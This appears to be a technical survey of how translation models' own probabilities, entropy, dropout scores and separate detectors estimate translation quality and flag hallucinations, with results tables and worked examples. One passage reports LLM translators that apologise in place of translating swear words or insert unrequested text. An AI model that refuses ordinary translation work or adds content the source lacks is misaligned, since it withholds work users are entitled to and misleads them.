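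The same must be largely true of Aya23. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used annotations from the same source and found that only about 5% of the tokens in its translations were marked as errors. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong tokens, so most of the 15 points must come from underconfidence. The 2020 result is therefore not good evidence that translation models in general are overconfident. The reversal doesn't prove that the older Transformers were underconfident, however, because the models and languages differ from those of 2020.

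Marashian and colleagues also tried entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Converting entropy to a confidence between 0 and 1 reduced the ECE to 0.06 and 0.05. But 95% of tokens were correct, so giving every token a confidence of 0.95 would give an ECE at least as low without identifying any errors.

Token probability is only modestly better than chance at finding errors. Sarti and colleagues measured average precision, which for a random score equals the share of tokens that are wrong. On Aya23's translations, probability reached 0.08 and entropy 0.10, compared with 0.05 for a random score. On translations by an NLLB model, probability reached 0.23, compared with 0.17 for a random score. Six professional editors had corrected those translations, and one editor's changes predicted the others' with an average precision between 0.24 and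 0.32. People disagree a good deal about which words need changing, so a calibration figure based on one annotator's marks is also uncertain.

### Learning a separate confidence score

Instead of repairing the probabilities, Lu and colleagues trained a Transformer to produce a second number for each token. During training, the model can ask for a hint, which mixes the right answer into its prediction, but it pays a penalty for doing so. A small extra layer outputs a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the reference token a probability $p$, the loss for that token is

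$$-\log\bigl(c\,p + (1 - c)\bigr) - \lambda \log c$$

The first term shrinks as the model uses more of the hint, and the second grows. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1. For a token with $p = 0.2$, the loss without a hint is 1.61, and lowering $c$ to 0.63 reduces it to 1.16. For a token with $p = 0.9$, any hint increases the total loss. The extra layer has to predict from the decoder's internal state whether a hint would lower the loss, and after training it does so without seeing a reference.

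To keep the model from relying on hints instead of learning difficult words, Lu and colleagues start with a high penalty for hints, lower it gradually and offer hints for only half of the examples. Translation quality stayed the same.

On 250 Chinese–English translations with hand-marked words, a randomly chosen correct word had a higher learned confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the model's ordinary probability. Running the model many times with dropout switched on did about as well as the learned confidence (86.5%) but takes far more computing. The learned confidence also correlated somewhat more strongly with human ratings of whole sentences than the average token probability did, with Pearson correlations of 0.569 against 0.529 for Romanian–English and 0.218 against 0.179 for English–German. It was better than the ordinary probability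 at recognising medical texts as unlike the news the model was trained on, but not at recognising translations of the Quran, which the ordinary probability already identified well.

All of these tests measure ranking. The learned score depends on the penalty, so it is not a probability of being correct. In the example with $p = 0.2$, doubling $\lambda$ moves the best value of $c$ from 0.63 to 0.83, even though $p$ stays the same.

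Lu and colleagues also used the score to adjust label smoothing, but they applied less smoothing to tokens with higher confidence, the opposite of Wang and colleagues' rule. This raised English–German BLEU from 27.40 to 27.75 at a beam size of 4, a gain of the same order as that from graduated smoothing. If two opposite rules both improve translations slightly, these gains are weak evidence that better calibration improves translation.

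A more recent method gets a larger gain in ranking from a similar extra layer. Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, leave the trained model unchanged and add a second output layer that scores each token independently, as SCONES does. For a base-size English–German Transformer, the new layer's score had a Pearson correlation of 0.586 with quality as estimated by XCOMET, a learned metric, against 0.199 for the ordinary probability. When the same model scored other systems' translations, the correlations with human ratings were only 0.166 and 0.076, respectively.

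## Model probability against human ratings in six language pairs

The results of studies that mark each token right or wrong depend heavily on who or what does the marking. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead asked professional translators to rate whole sentences, then checked whether translations with higher model scores got higher ratings. This tests whether the score can be used to compare translations of different sentences, as an agency must do when it can check only some of its output. Quality-estimation systems could already make this comparison, but they needed thousands of rated translations for training. The researchers wanted to use numbers that a translation model produces anyway.

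They objected to both earlier ways of measuring calibration. Kumar and Sarawagi had counted how often a model's output matches the reference, using error measures from yes-or-no classification that don't transfer easily to translation. Ott and colleagues had compared the model's probabilities with human translations, but a sentence has many correct translations and researchers usually have only one. The second objection applies to Ott and colleagues' set-level test, which used one reference per sentence, but less to their comparison with ten translators.

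Human ratings avoid both problems, but a correlation with them doesn't measure calibration. Fomicheva and colleagues often describe their results as evidence about calibration, although most of those results concern how well the score separates good translations from bad ones.

### Six systems and their ratings

The sentences came from Wikipedia and were 50 to 150 characters long. Transformers translated 10,000 of them for each language pair, and the correlations below come from test sets of 1,000. For German and Chinese, the researchers chose English sentences that shared few words with the training data, because otherwise these two systems might have produced too few bad translations.

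Raters scored translations from 0 to 100. A score of 10 or less meant the translation was incorrect, 30 to 50 meant it had major mistakes, and more than 90 meant it was perfect. Three translators rated each sentence. If their ratings were more than 30 points apart, another translator replaced the one whose rating differed most. Three people from a second company then rated the test sentences again. The researchers standardised each person's ratings so that strict and lenient raters counted equally, then averaged them.

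The model's score was the length-normalised log-probability of its translation.

| Language pair | Training sentence pairs | Average rating | Middle half of ratings | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 3.9 million | 68.8 | 50.1 to 92.3 | 0.647 |
| Estonian–English | 880,000 | 64.4 | 40.5 to 89.3 | 0.486 |
| Nepali–English | 564,000 | 37.7 | 23.3 to 49.0 | 0.482 |
| Sinhala–English | 647,000 | 51.4 | 26.0 to 77.7 | 0.399 |
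| English–Chinese | 22.6 million | 67.0 | 58.7 to 79.0 | 0.257 |
| English–German | 23.7 million | 84.8 | 80.7 to 92.7 | 0.208 |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in human ratings that model probability accounts for. It is 42% for Romanian–English and only 4% for English–German, although English–German had the best translations of the six language pairs.

### Why the best translations gave the lowest correlation

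Fomicheva and colleagues explain the low English–German figure mainly by the lack of variation in quality. Most of the translations were good, so there was little difference for a score to detect. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Suppose a score follows quality $Q$ with slope $b$ and some random noise. If $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of quality and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the noise, the correlation is

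$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

With a slope of 1 and noise of 20 points, the correlation is 0.71 if quality varies by 20 points and 0.24 if it varies by only 5.

The spread of the ratings can be used to check this explanation. The middle half of the ratings spans 42 points for Romanian–English and 12 for English–German. If the two models' scores were equally noisy, narrowing the Romanian range of quality to match the German one would lower the Romanian correlation from 0.647 to about 0.23, close to the 0.208 observed for German. This estimate is crude because the middle half leaves out the few very bad translations, which strongly affect a Pearson correlation. Still, the German model's score may be as informative as the Romanian model's.

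Restriction of range doesn't explain every difference. Sinhala–English ratings vary the most, and the same calculation predicts a correlation of 0.72 for this pair, but the observed correlation is 0.399. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that the Sinhala and Nepali models may have overfitted their small training sets, and that the larger networks used for these languages may also be worse calibrated.

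As a translation system improves, the correlation between its score and human ratings can therefore fall even if the score is as informative as before. A low correlation for a strong system is not evidence that its probabilities have become worse. But a score that accounts for 4% of the variation in ratings still puts translations in nearly random order, which is a practical problem for the system's users.

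Human ratings are also less helpful when translations are similar in quality. Two people who rated the same English–German translation differed by an average of 13.7 points, more than the interquartile range of all ratings. Averaging six ratings reduces but doesn't remove this noise. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators rated 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of the ten ratings for each translation averaged 15.6 points. When the annotators' ratings were used to choose between two translations of the same text, the choices matched an expert-revised standard only 54.7% of the time on average.

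### Two translations with nearly the same score

The average obscures cases in which model probability ranks translations wrongly. Raters gave two Estonian–English translations 62 and 1 out of 100, but the one rated 1 had a slightly higher length-normalised log-probability, −0.48 against −0.50 (about 0.62 and 0.61 per token).

The individual token probabilities looked very different. In the bad translation, they rose and fell sharply from one word to the next. Common function words had very high probabilities, while the words that carried the meaning had low ones. Two invented translations of ten tokens each show how this can happen:

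| Token log-probabilities | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Eight tokens at −0.05, two at −2.20 | −0.48 | 0.86 |

The second translation could be a fluent sentence in which the model guessed both nouns.

Fomicheva and colleagues also used the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities as a score, with more variation predicting lower quality. It correlated better with human ratings than the average log-probability did for English–German (0.264 against 0.208), English–Chinese (0.301 against 0.257) and Sinhala–English (0.418 against 0.399), and slightly worse for the other three pairs. The standard deviation doesn't measure how high the probabilities are, so a translation in which every token has a probability of 0.1 would get the best possible score.

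They also tried softmax entropy, which takes in the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose. If $p_j(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $j$ of an output with $J$ tokens, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{v} p_j(v)\log p_j(v)$$

The same token probability can occur with very different entropies. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy at that position is 0.69, and the model may be splitting its probability between two good wordings. If 50 other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65, and the model probably can't predict well what comes next.

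Entropy correlated better with human ratings than the average log-probability did for Sinhala–English (0.457 against 0.399) and Nepali–English (0.528 against 0.482), the two pairs with the least training data. It correlated less well for the other four pairs.

### Scoring with parts of the network switched off

The largest gains came from Monte Carlo dropout. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, but here the researchers left it on while the model scored its finished translation. They repeated the scoring 30 times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and averaged the results:

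$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30}\frac{\log P_n(y \mid x)}{J}$$

$P_n$ is the probability from the $n$th version of the network. Most versions should still give a translation a high probability if the training data contained plenty of evidence for it. Switching off a few connections can sharply lower that probability when the translation depends on patterns the network has barely learned. Using more than 10 repetitions improved the results very little further.

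This improved on the ordinary score for all six pairs, raising the correlation for Estonian–English from 0.486 to 0.642. The variance of the 30 scores alone worked much less well, with a correlation of 0.356 for Estonian–English, because it doesn't measure how probable the translation was.

Dropout can also produce new translations. Each version of the network translates the sentence again, and the score is the average Meteor similarity between all pairs of outputs. One Estonian sentence says that people catch Nile perch and kapenta, a small fish, in Lake Tanganyika. The model translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout, one version had "silver bullet" instead of "silver thread", and another was "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin." For a correctly translated sentence about a split between internal and external viewpoints,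 the versions differed only in details, such as "gap" for "split".

This method resembles the expected BLEU of Kumar and Sarawagi, but it gets varied outputs by changing the network rather than by sampling from one network. It takes more computation than averaging scores because the system must generate every translation anew. It can also give a sentence a low score just because it has several good translations.

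The table compares these scores with the trained systems of the time. The signs are reversed for entropy and variation, where high values mean low confidence.

| Score | Sinhala | Nepali | Estonian | Romanian | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Variation between tokens | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.595 | 0.264 | 0.301 |
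| Softmax entropy | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.147 | 0.251 |
| Average log-probability with dropout | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Agreement between dropout outputs | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |
| Predictor-Estimator (trained) | 0.374 | 0.386 | 0.477 | 0.685 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
| BERT-BiRNN (trained) | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

Predictor-Estimator and BERT-BiRNN were each trained on 7,000 rated translations per language pair. Predictor-Estimator was also trained on the translation models' training data, while BERT-BiRNN built on BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The ordinary log-probability, which needs no ratings, did better than Predictor-Estimator for every pair except Romanian–English. BERT-BiRNN did better than the log-probability for all six pairs, but the dropout scores were about as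 good as BERT-BiRNN's for four of them. In 2020, a user with access to the translation model therefore had little reason to use a trained estimator for a language with few rated translations.

### Text unlike the training data

A useful confidence score should fall when a model translates text unlike its training data. Fomicheva and colleagues tested this with the Estonian–English model. They compared a test set from the same sources as the training data with the 500 Wikipedia sentences that differed most from that data, as measured by the encoder's internal vectors.

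| Average score | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-probability | −0.440 | −0.445 |
| Log-probability with dropout | −0.592 | −0.685 |

The ordinary scores correspond to per-token probabilities of 0.644 on familiar text and 0.641 on unfamiliar text, so the model was almost equally confident on both. With dropout, the probability fell from 0.553 on familiar text to 0.504 on unfamiliar text, a statistically significant difference.

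The researchers treat the lack of a drop as a sign of overconfidence. That is plausible, but it assumes that the translations of unfamiliar text were worse, and the researchers don't report ratings for these two samples. If the two sets of translations were equally good, equal scores would be correct. The test does show that dropout makes the score sensitive to unfamiliar text, which could help a service that translates any text its users submit.

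### Better correlations from worse translations

To see how much the results depended on the system, Fomicheva and colleagues translated 400 of the Estonian sentences in several other ways and had raters assess each version.

| Method | Average rating | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, beam search | 58.9 | 0.482 |
| Transformer, sampling | 42.0 | 0.533 |
| Transformer, diverse beam search | 55.1 | 0.424 |
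| Recurrent network, beam search | 43.6 | 0.502 |
| Mixture of experts | 51.2 | 0.449 |
| Ensemble of four Transformers | 61.2 | 0.538 |

The correlation between model probability and human ratings did not improve with diverse beam search, which makes the candidates differ more from one another, or with the mixture of experts, which translates each sentence with one of five components. Sampling improved the correlation, although its translations were 17 points worse than those of beam search. The researchers connect the improvement with Ott and colleagues' finding that samples reflect the model's distribution better than beam-search outputs do.

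A wider range of translation quality could also explain the increase. Sampling produces some good translations and many bad ones, which makes quality easier to predict from the score, and the same may be true of the weaker recurrent network. The researchers report only average ratings for these systems, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from this wider range. Either way, a slightly more predictive score would not justify much worse translations.

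The ensemble is more useful because it improved both translation quality and the correlation. It consists of four Transformers that started training from different random values, and it averages their probabilities for each next token. If some of the networks give a token a low probability, its average falls. Fomicheva and colleagues recommend either an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout for estimating quality from a model's own scores. An ensemble requires training and running several models, while dropout requires only one model but has to score each translation many more times.

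The sample is too small to rank these methods firmly. With 400 sentences, a correlation near 0.5 has a margin of error of almost 0.08, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Dropout also raised the correlation less on these 400 sentences (from 0.482 to 0.526) than on the full Estonian test set (from 0.486 to 0.642).

The researchers trained the Estonian–English model for 60 passes through the data and tested it after each one. Translation quality levelled off, but the correlation between score and quality kept getting worse. Once a model predicts most training tokens correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident, as Guo and colleagues had already observed in image classifiers. The researchers measured quality with Meteor, so the test doesn't directly show how the correlation with human ratings changed. Still, engineers who choose the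 version of a model that translates best may get less informative scores than an earlier version would give.

### Trained estimators since 2020

Trained estimators have improved a great deal since then. The best recent comparison comes from WMT, the annual conference that runs machine translation's main competitions. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 methods of scoring translations in 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. The organisers selected the source texts for difficulty, and the texts were longer than in earlier years.

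One entry, UvA-MT, scored each translation by the average likelihood that a version of the language model Gemma 3 12B assigned to the translation's tokens. Its developers had first trained the model to assign higher likelihood to better translations, so this test was more favourable to model probability than one with an ordinary translation model.

These are results for the 14 language pairs with references. "Same source" measures how accurately a method orders translations of the same source text, including ties. "Systems" measures how well the method agrees with human raters about which of two translation systems is better.

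| Method | Basis of the score | Same source | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UvA-MT | Average token likelihood | 0.464 | 0.466 |
| CometKiwi22 | Network trained on human ratings | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Gemma 3 12B trained on human ratings | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Instructions to GPT-4.1 mini | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instructions to a language model | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | Instructions to a language model | 0.352 | 0.833 |
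| Sentinel-cand | Only the translation, without its source | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| Sentinel-src | Only the source text | 0.193 | 0.509 |

None of these methods used a reference. UvA-MT and MetricX-25-QE started from the same language model, but MetricX-25-QE, which was trained on human ratings, did clearly better on both measures. UvA-MT even did worse than Sentinel-cand, which the organisers included as a check because it can't detect whether a translation matches its source. But UvA-MT was better at ordering translations of the same text than Claude 4 and several other general language models that the organisers prompted for ratings.

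UvA-MT's result for whole systems was no better than that of Sentinel-src, which is not given the translations and so cannot distinguish between systems. One likely reason is that a model's likelihood partly measures how closely a text resembles what the model would write. UvA-MT also took part in the translation competition, so it was scoring its own output alongside that of its competitors. Dinh and Niehues likewise found that a Transformer's probability was a very poor guide to the quality of other systems' translations.

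The WMT25 results don't directly update the 2020 results, because Fomicheva and colleagues compared a model's translations of different sentences, while the WMT25 measures compare different systems' translations of the same text. The top estimator at WMT25 isn't necessarily the best one for choosing which of 10,000 sentences to check first.

UvA-MT did better at finding catastrophic translations, which Lavie and colleagues define as those rated below 10 out of 100. Many of these were in the wrong language, dialect or script. Averaged over six languages, UvA-MT ranked sixth among the automatic methods, just behind CometKiwi22 and one other trained network. Each method used the threshold that worked best on these same translations, so all of them would probably do worse on new text.

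By 2026, language models prompted to rate translations scored well above CometKiwi22. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from that year's WMT competition for eight language pairs. They use a correlation-based measure for single texts and the same measure as in 2025 for whole systems. Without references, Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 0.830 over the two measures and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.828, compared with 0.575 for CometKiwi22. The reproduced results don't include a method based on a model's own probabilities. UvA-MT was behind CometKiwi22 in 2025, so such a method would need to have improved greatly to match the best judges.

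WMT (2026) also introduced a task in which systems detect error-free segments instead of predicting a continuous score. This suits strong translation systems, whose users mainly want to know which sentences need no editing. Because each segment gets a yes-or-no answer, researchers could also use such data to measure calibration for whole segments.

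## Detecting translations that are detached from the source

Translation systems sometimes produce text that the source sentence doesn't support, which researchers call hallucination. It is rare, but a user who can't read the source language can't easily notice it when the output is fluent. A model's score might help flag this kind of severe failure.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, distinguish three kinds. Their examples come from a German–English system.

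| Kind | Subject of the German sentence | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | Moving into the rooms and opening the windows to see the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Strongly detached | Expensive bus and underground tickets, above all in Stockholm | A sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm |
| Oscillating | When people speak of an "aporia" | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |

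Omissions and mistranslated names don't count as hallucinations here, however serious they are.

### Finding hallucinations among 1.3 million translations

Earlier studies often provoked hallucinations, for example by adding noise to the source sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues studied those that occur on clean, familiar text. They trained a base-size Transformer on two-thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs, removed badly matched pairs from the other third, and used the model to translate the 1.3 million sentences left, with a beam size of 5.

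There were too many translations to check them all, so the researchers used ten detection methods to choose which ones to label. They generally took the 250 translations that each method scored worst and another 250 from its worst 0.4% (about 5,000 sentences). Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations and found 2,048 correct ones, 1,073 with other errors and 294 hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillating. On 400 translations that two people labelled, they agreed closely about full detachment and oscillation (kappa scores of 0.89 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less about strong detachment (0.45).

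A hallucination that none of the ten methods flagged had little chance of entering this dataset. Recall here is therefore the share of known hallucinations that a detector catches.

### Log-probability against nine other detectors

Length-normalised log-probability was the best detector that works without a reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, which needs one.

Most methods designed to detect detached translations did badly. A check for repeated phrases flagged 32 translations, all of them oscillating hallucinations, but missed the other 54. A check for identical outputs from different sources flagged 47 translations, of which only 10 were hallucinations. Almost all the translations produced with attention fixed on the source's end-of-sequence token were correct, although some researchers had assumed that this pattern indicates hallucination. The quality estimator COMET-QE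 detected ordinary errors well but missed nearly all the fully detached outputs, perhaps because its training data contained few translations that bad.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) compares the precision of several detectors on the same data, where precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations. At a threshold that caught 90% of hallucinations, log-probability had a precision of 13.9%. Flagging translations at random would give 9.5%, since 323 of the 3,415 translations were hallucinations. To catch about 291 of them, log-probability had to flag roughly 2,090 translations. For fully detached hallucinations alone, its precision was 31.0%. Log-probability, the best method of early 2022, was therefore poor at detecting hallucinations of every kind but more useful for detecting the worst kind.

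### Why hallucinations tend to score low

Log-probability was a poor guide to human ratings of English–German translations, mainly because most of the translations were similarly good. A translation and a sentence unrelated to the source differ much more in quality than those translations did from each other.

Beam search also makes hallucinations easier to detect, because it returns an unrelated sentence only if it has found nothing that scores better. When the model can interpret the source, a faithful translation should easily outscore an unrelated one, so a hallucination usually means that the faithful candidates scored badly too. A low score then shows that the search found no translation to which the model assigned a high probability.

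In a further experiment, Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low log-probability and produced ten alternatives for each with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Using COMET-QE to choose the best alternative raised the share of correct translations from 33% to 85% and cut the share of hallucinations by two-thirds. If slightly altering the network is enough to produce a correct translation, the model probably did not strongly favor the hallucination.

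Low scores also have harmless causes. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, give these English–Spanish examples from NLLB-200:

| Source | Output | Average log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full sentence about Wikipedia | Correct translation | −0.74 | 0.48 |
| "Oh" | A question meaning "Why don't you do it?" | −2.18 | 0.11 |
| "Kemet." | "Kemet." | −2.76 | 0.06 |

The third output is correct, but it is a single rare name, and the model gave it a lower score than the hallucination.

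### Hallucinations that escape

To measure how well a score detects a given kind of hallucination, one can set its threshold to catch 90% of that kind and see what share of other translations it wrongly flags. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reports these shares for log-probability on German–English data: 4.6% for fully detached outputs, 65.4% for strongly detached outputs and 73.0% for oscillating ones.

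Dale and colleagues found that some strongly detached outputs scored like fully detached ones, while others scored like ordinary errors.

Oscillating outputs can score well because repetition is predictable. Suppose an output has 30 tokens, and the model gives the first six a probability of 0.2 each. After that it repeats itself, and each of the other 24 tokens has a probability of 0.95. The average log-probability is

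$$\frac{6\log 0.2 + 24\log 0.95}{30} \approx -0.36$$

or about 0.70 per token. A good translation with a probability of 0.6 for every token would score lower.

This can even give hallucinations higher log-probabilities than other translations. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues also tested Nepali–English and Romanian–English translations that people had already rated for quality. They counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of its three raters gave it 1 out of 100. Nearly all of the 237 Romanian–English hallucinations were fully detached, and a random hallucination had a lower log-probability than a random other translation 92% of the time. Nearly all of the 30 Nepali–English hallucinations were oscillating, and they had the lower log-probability only 26% of the time. Yet in Fomicheva and colleagues' tests, log-probability had a correlation of 0.482 with human ratings for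 Nepali–English, so a correlation of that size doesn't guarantee that the worst translations get the lowest scores.

The score also barely detects omissions. In *HalOmi*, log-probability ranked translations correctly by severity 79% of the time for hallucinations but only 56% for omissions, where guessing would give 50%. The score also misses copies of the source that the model assigns high probability, though a simple text comparison finds these, and a phrase counter finds the more severe repetitions.

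### Percentile thresholds and false alarms

Using a score to flag detached translations requires a threshold. Guerreiro and colleagues set theirs at about the 0.4th percentile, so that about 0.4% of translations of clean, familiar text score below it. They got very similar results when they estimated the threshold from 10,000 translations instead of 1.3 million, although the threshold from the smaller sample depends on only the 40 lowest scores.

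The percentile fixes how many alarms there will be on similar text. If a share $h$ of translations are hallucinations and the threshold flags a share $f$ of all translations, then

$$\text{precision} = \text{recall} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

Earlier studies reported hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2% on familiar text. At 0.2%, 100,000 translations would contain 200 hallucinations. The recall figures below are invented, and the other figures follow from them.

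| Percentile | Alarms | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 400 | 120 (60%) | 280 | 30% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 150 (75%) | 850 | 15% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 180 (90%) | 4,820 | 3.6% |

With the threshold at the 0.4th percentile, even a perfect detector would have only 50% precision, because there are twice as many alarms as hallucinations. Raising recall from 60% to 90% catches 60 more hallucinations but adds 4,540 false alarms. If a batch of similar text contained no hallucinations, the 0.4th percentile threshold would still produce about 400 alarms.

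Some false alarms are still useful to a checker because the translation contains another kind of error. In the sample of 200 flagged translations, two-thirds had an error of some kind, including hallucinations. That sample came from the labelled dataset, where the very lowest scores are overrepresented, so the share among all 5,000 flagged translations is probably smaller. False alarms also do less harm if the system responds by translating the sentence again. In the dropout experiment, almost all the initially correct translations stayed correct.

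### Source contributions, sentence similarity and attention

Detectors that look for detachment directly soon did better than log-probability. Dale and colleagues tried one that uses the translation model's internal calculations and several that use other networks.

The internal method, ALTI+, breaks down each layer's output into contributions from individual tokens. For each token of the translation, it estimates how much of the prediction came from the source and how much from the words already written. A low average contribution from the source suggests a hallucination.

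LaBSE is a separate network that maps sentences in many languages to vectors, giving similar vectors to sentences that are translations of each other. Low similarity between the source and output vectors suggests that the translation is detached. Another method, labelled "Entailment" below, uses a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and applies it in both directions between source and output.

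| Detector | Precision at 90% recall, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| Entailment | 24.1% | 60.4% |

LaBSE was nearly twice as precise as log-probability at detecting hallucinations overall, and more than twice as precise for fully detached ones. ALTI+ detected fully detached translations almost as well without needing a second network. It averages over the whole output, which may be why it is no better than log-probability when only part of the output is detached.

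The comparison is somewhat biased against log-probability, which was one of the ten methods used to select translations for labelling. The dataset therefore contains many correct translations that log-probability wrongly flagged. LaBSE and ALTI+ were not among the ten, so correct translations that they would wrongly flag are probably rarer in the dataset than in ordinary output.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues returned to attention, but without assuming which pattern is suspicious. They averaged the attention each source token received during translation and compared these averages with those for good translations of similar length. They measured the difference using optimal transport, which finds the least "work" needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Their final detector also checks whether attention is concentrated on very few tokens. At 90% recall, it wrongly flagged 47.6%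 of other translations, compared with 59.0% for log-probability and 26.9% for LaBSE. Most of the improvement over log-probability came from oscillating outputs, where the false-alarm rate fell from 73.0% to 41.4%, lower than LaBSE's 50.3%. For strongly detached outputs, the detector was no better than log-probability.

*HalOmi* then tested these methods in 18 translation directions, with 144 to 197 hand-labelled translations by NLLB-200 in each. Log-probability ordered 79% of pairs correctly by severity, LaBSE 78%, ALTI+ 74% and the optimal transport method 53%, barely better than chance. Dale and colleagues conclude that the earlier rankings depended on a single language pair. The choice of examples may also have contributed to the different results, because this time LaBSE and ALTI+ were used to help select the translations, so the test set included their false alarms.

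The detectors that use other networks did worst on languages such as Kashmiri and Manipuri, which made up little of those networks' training data. The exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, a network that predicts how similar a source and its translation are in meaning. It matched the best methods on widely used languages and beat them on the others. But it was not used to select the examples, so it may have had the same advantage that LaBSE had earlier.

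Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) question the idea behind ALTI+ in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They provoked English–Chinese hallucinations by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a random token, then compared each hallucination with the model's translation of the unaltered sentence. The source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the good translations. Unlike in the good translations, a few source tokens made most of that contribution, and the pattern hardly changed from one output token to the next. A small classifier built on these two signs also detected natural hallucinations, and outperformed classifiers based on quality estimation or large pre-trained models.

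The two findings about source contributions need not conflict, because provoked hallucinations can differ from natural ones. *HalOmi* found that log-probability was a better detector than ALTI+ on natural output, but that ALTI+ was better (83% against 72%) when NLLB-200's attention to the source was deliberately weakened.

### Newer systems and language models

In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) altered correct English translations of Sinhala text by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites or having a model rewrite the sentence. They then trained a detector to find the altered words. The detector ranked a random altered sentence as more suspicious than a random correct one 97% of the time, compared with 88% for log-probability. When they tuned a combination of the detector, log-probability and LaBSE, log-probability got a weight of zero.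 The test favours the detector, which was trained on the same kinds of alteration, and it measures how a model scores edited sentences rather than its own mistakes.

They also ran the detector on the beam-search output of eight translation systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 of the 1,485 translations from each. For the strong NLLB models, log-probability correlated weakly with the detector's score, and the researchers infer that these models were confident about most of the flagged translations. Their counts suggest otherwise, because 28 of the smaller NLLB model's 51 flagged translations were among the 30% with the lowest log-probability. Across all eight systems, this share was between 55% and 67%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Sentence length may explain some of the overlap. The researchers added up log-probabilities without averaging them, which tends to give longer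 sentences lower totals, and longer sentences also have more words for the detector to flag. Nobody labelled these outputs by hand, so it is unclear how many were hallucinations.

Language models that translate also add unwanted text. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes such additions at a commercial translation provider. Some models produced an apology instead of translating swear words, or put a friendly remark before the translation. Others added a few plausible words. In one Dutch translation, "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became North Korea's program, although the source didn't name the country. LaBSE often misses such additions because the rest of the translation is right.

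Average log-probability would also miss them if only two or three tokens in a long sentence were improbable. A refusal might even score well, since a model trained to decline certain requests has learned to assign refusals high probability. These studies did not directly test either possibility. Vasileva and Sim used a trained quality estimator and a search for unaligned words, while *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) used BLASER 2.0-QE with a fixed threshold to collect a language model's hallucinations. The closest evidence is UvA-MT's fairly good result on catastrophic translations at WMT25, but that model had special training and was mostly scoring other systems' output.

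## When several wordings are correct

A translation can also score low because the source sentence has several good translations and the model divides the probability among them. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, argue that this makes translation models appear less confident in their output than they should.

Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so two equally good tokens can get at most 0.5 each. A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a translation with five such choices can have a probability of at most $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$, even if the model is certain about everything else.

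"Underconfident" means something slightly different here than in the calibration tests. A token's probability may match the chance that the reference contains it but understate the chance that it is acceptable, which is what most users want to know.

### One model that transcribes and translates

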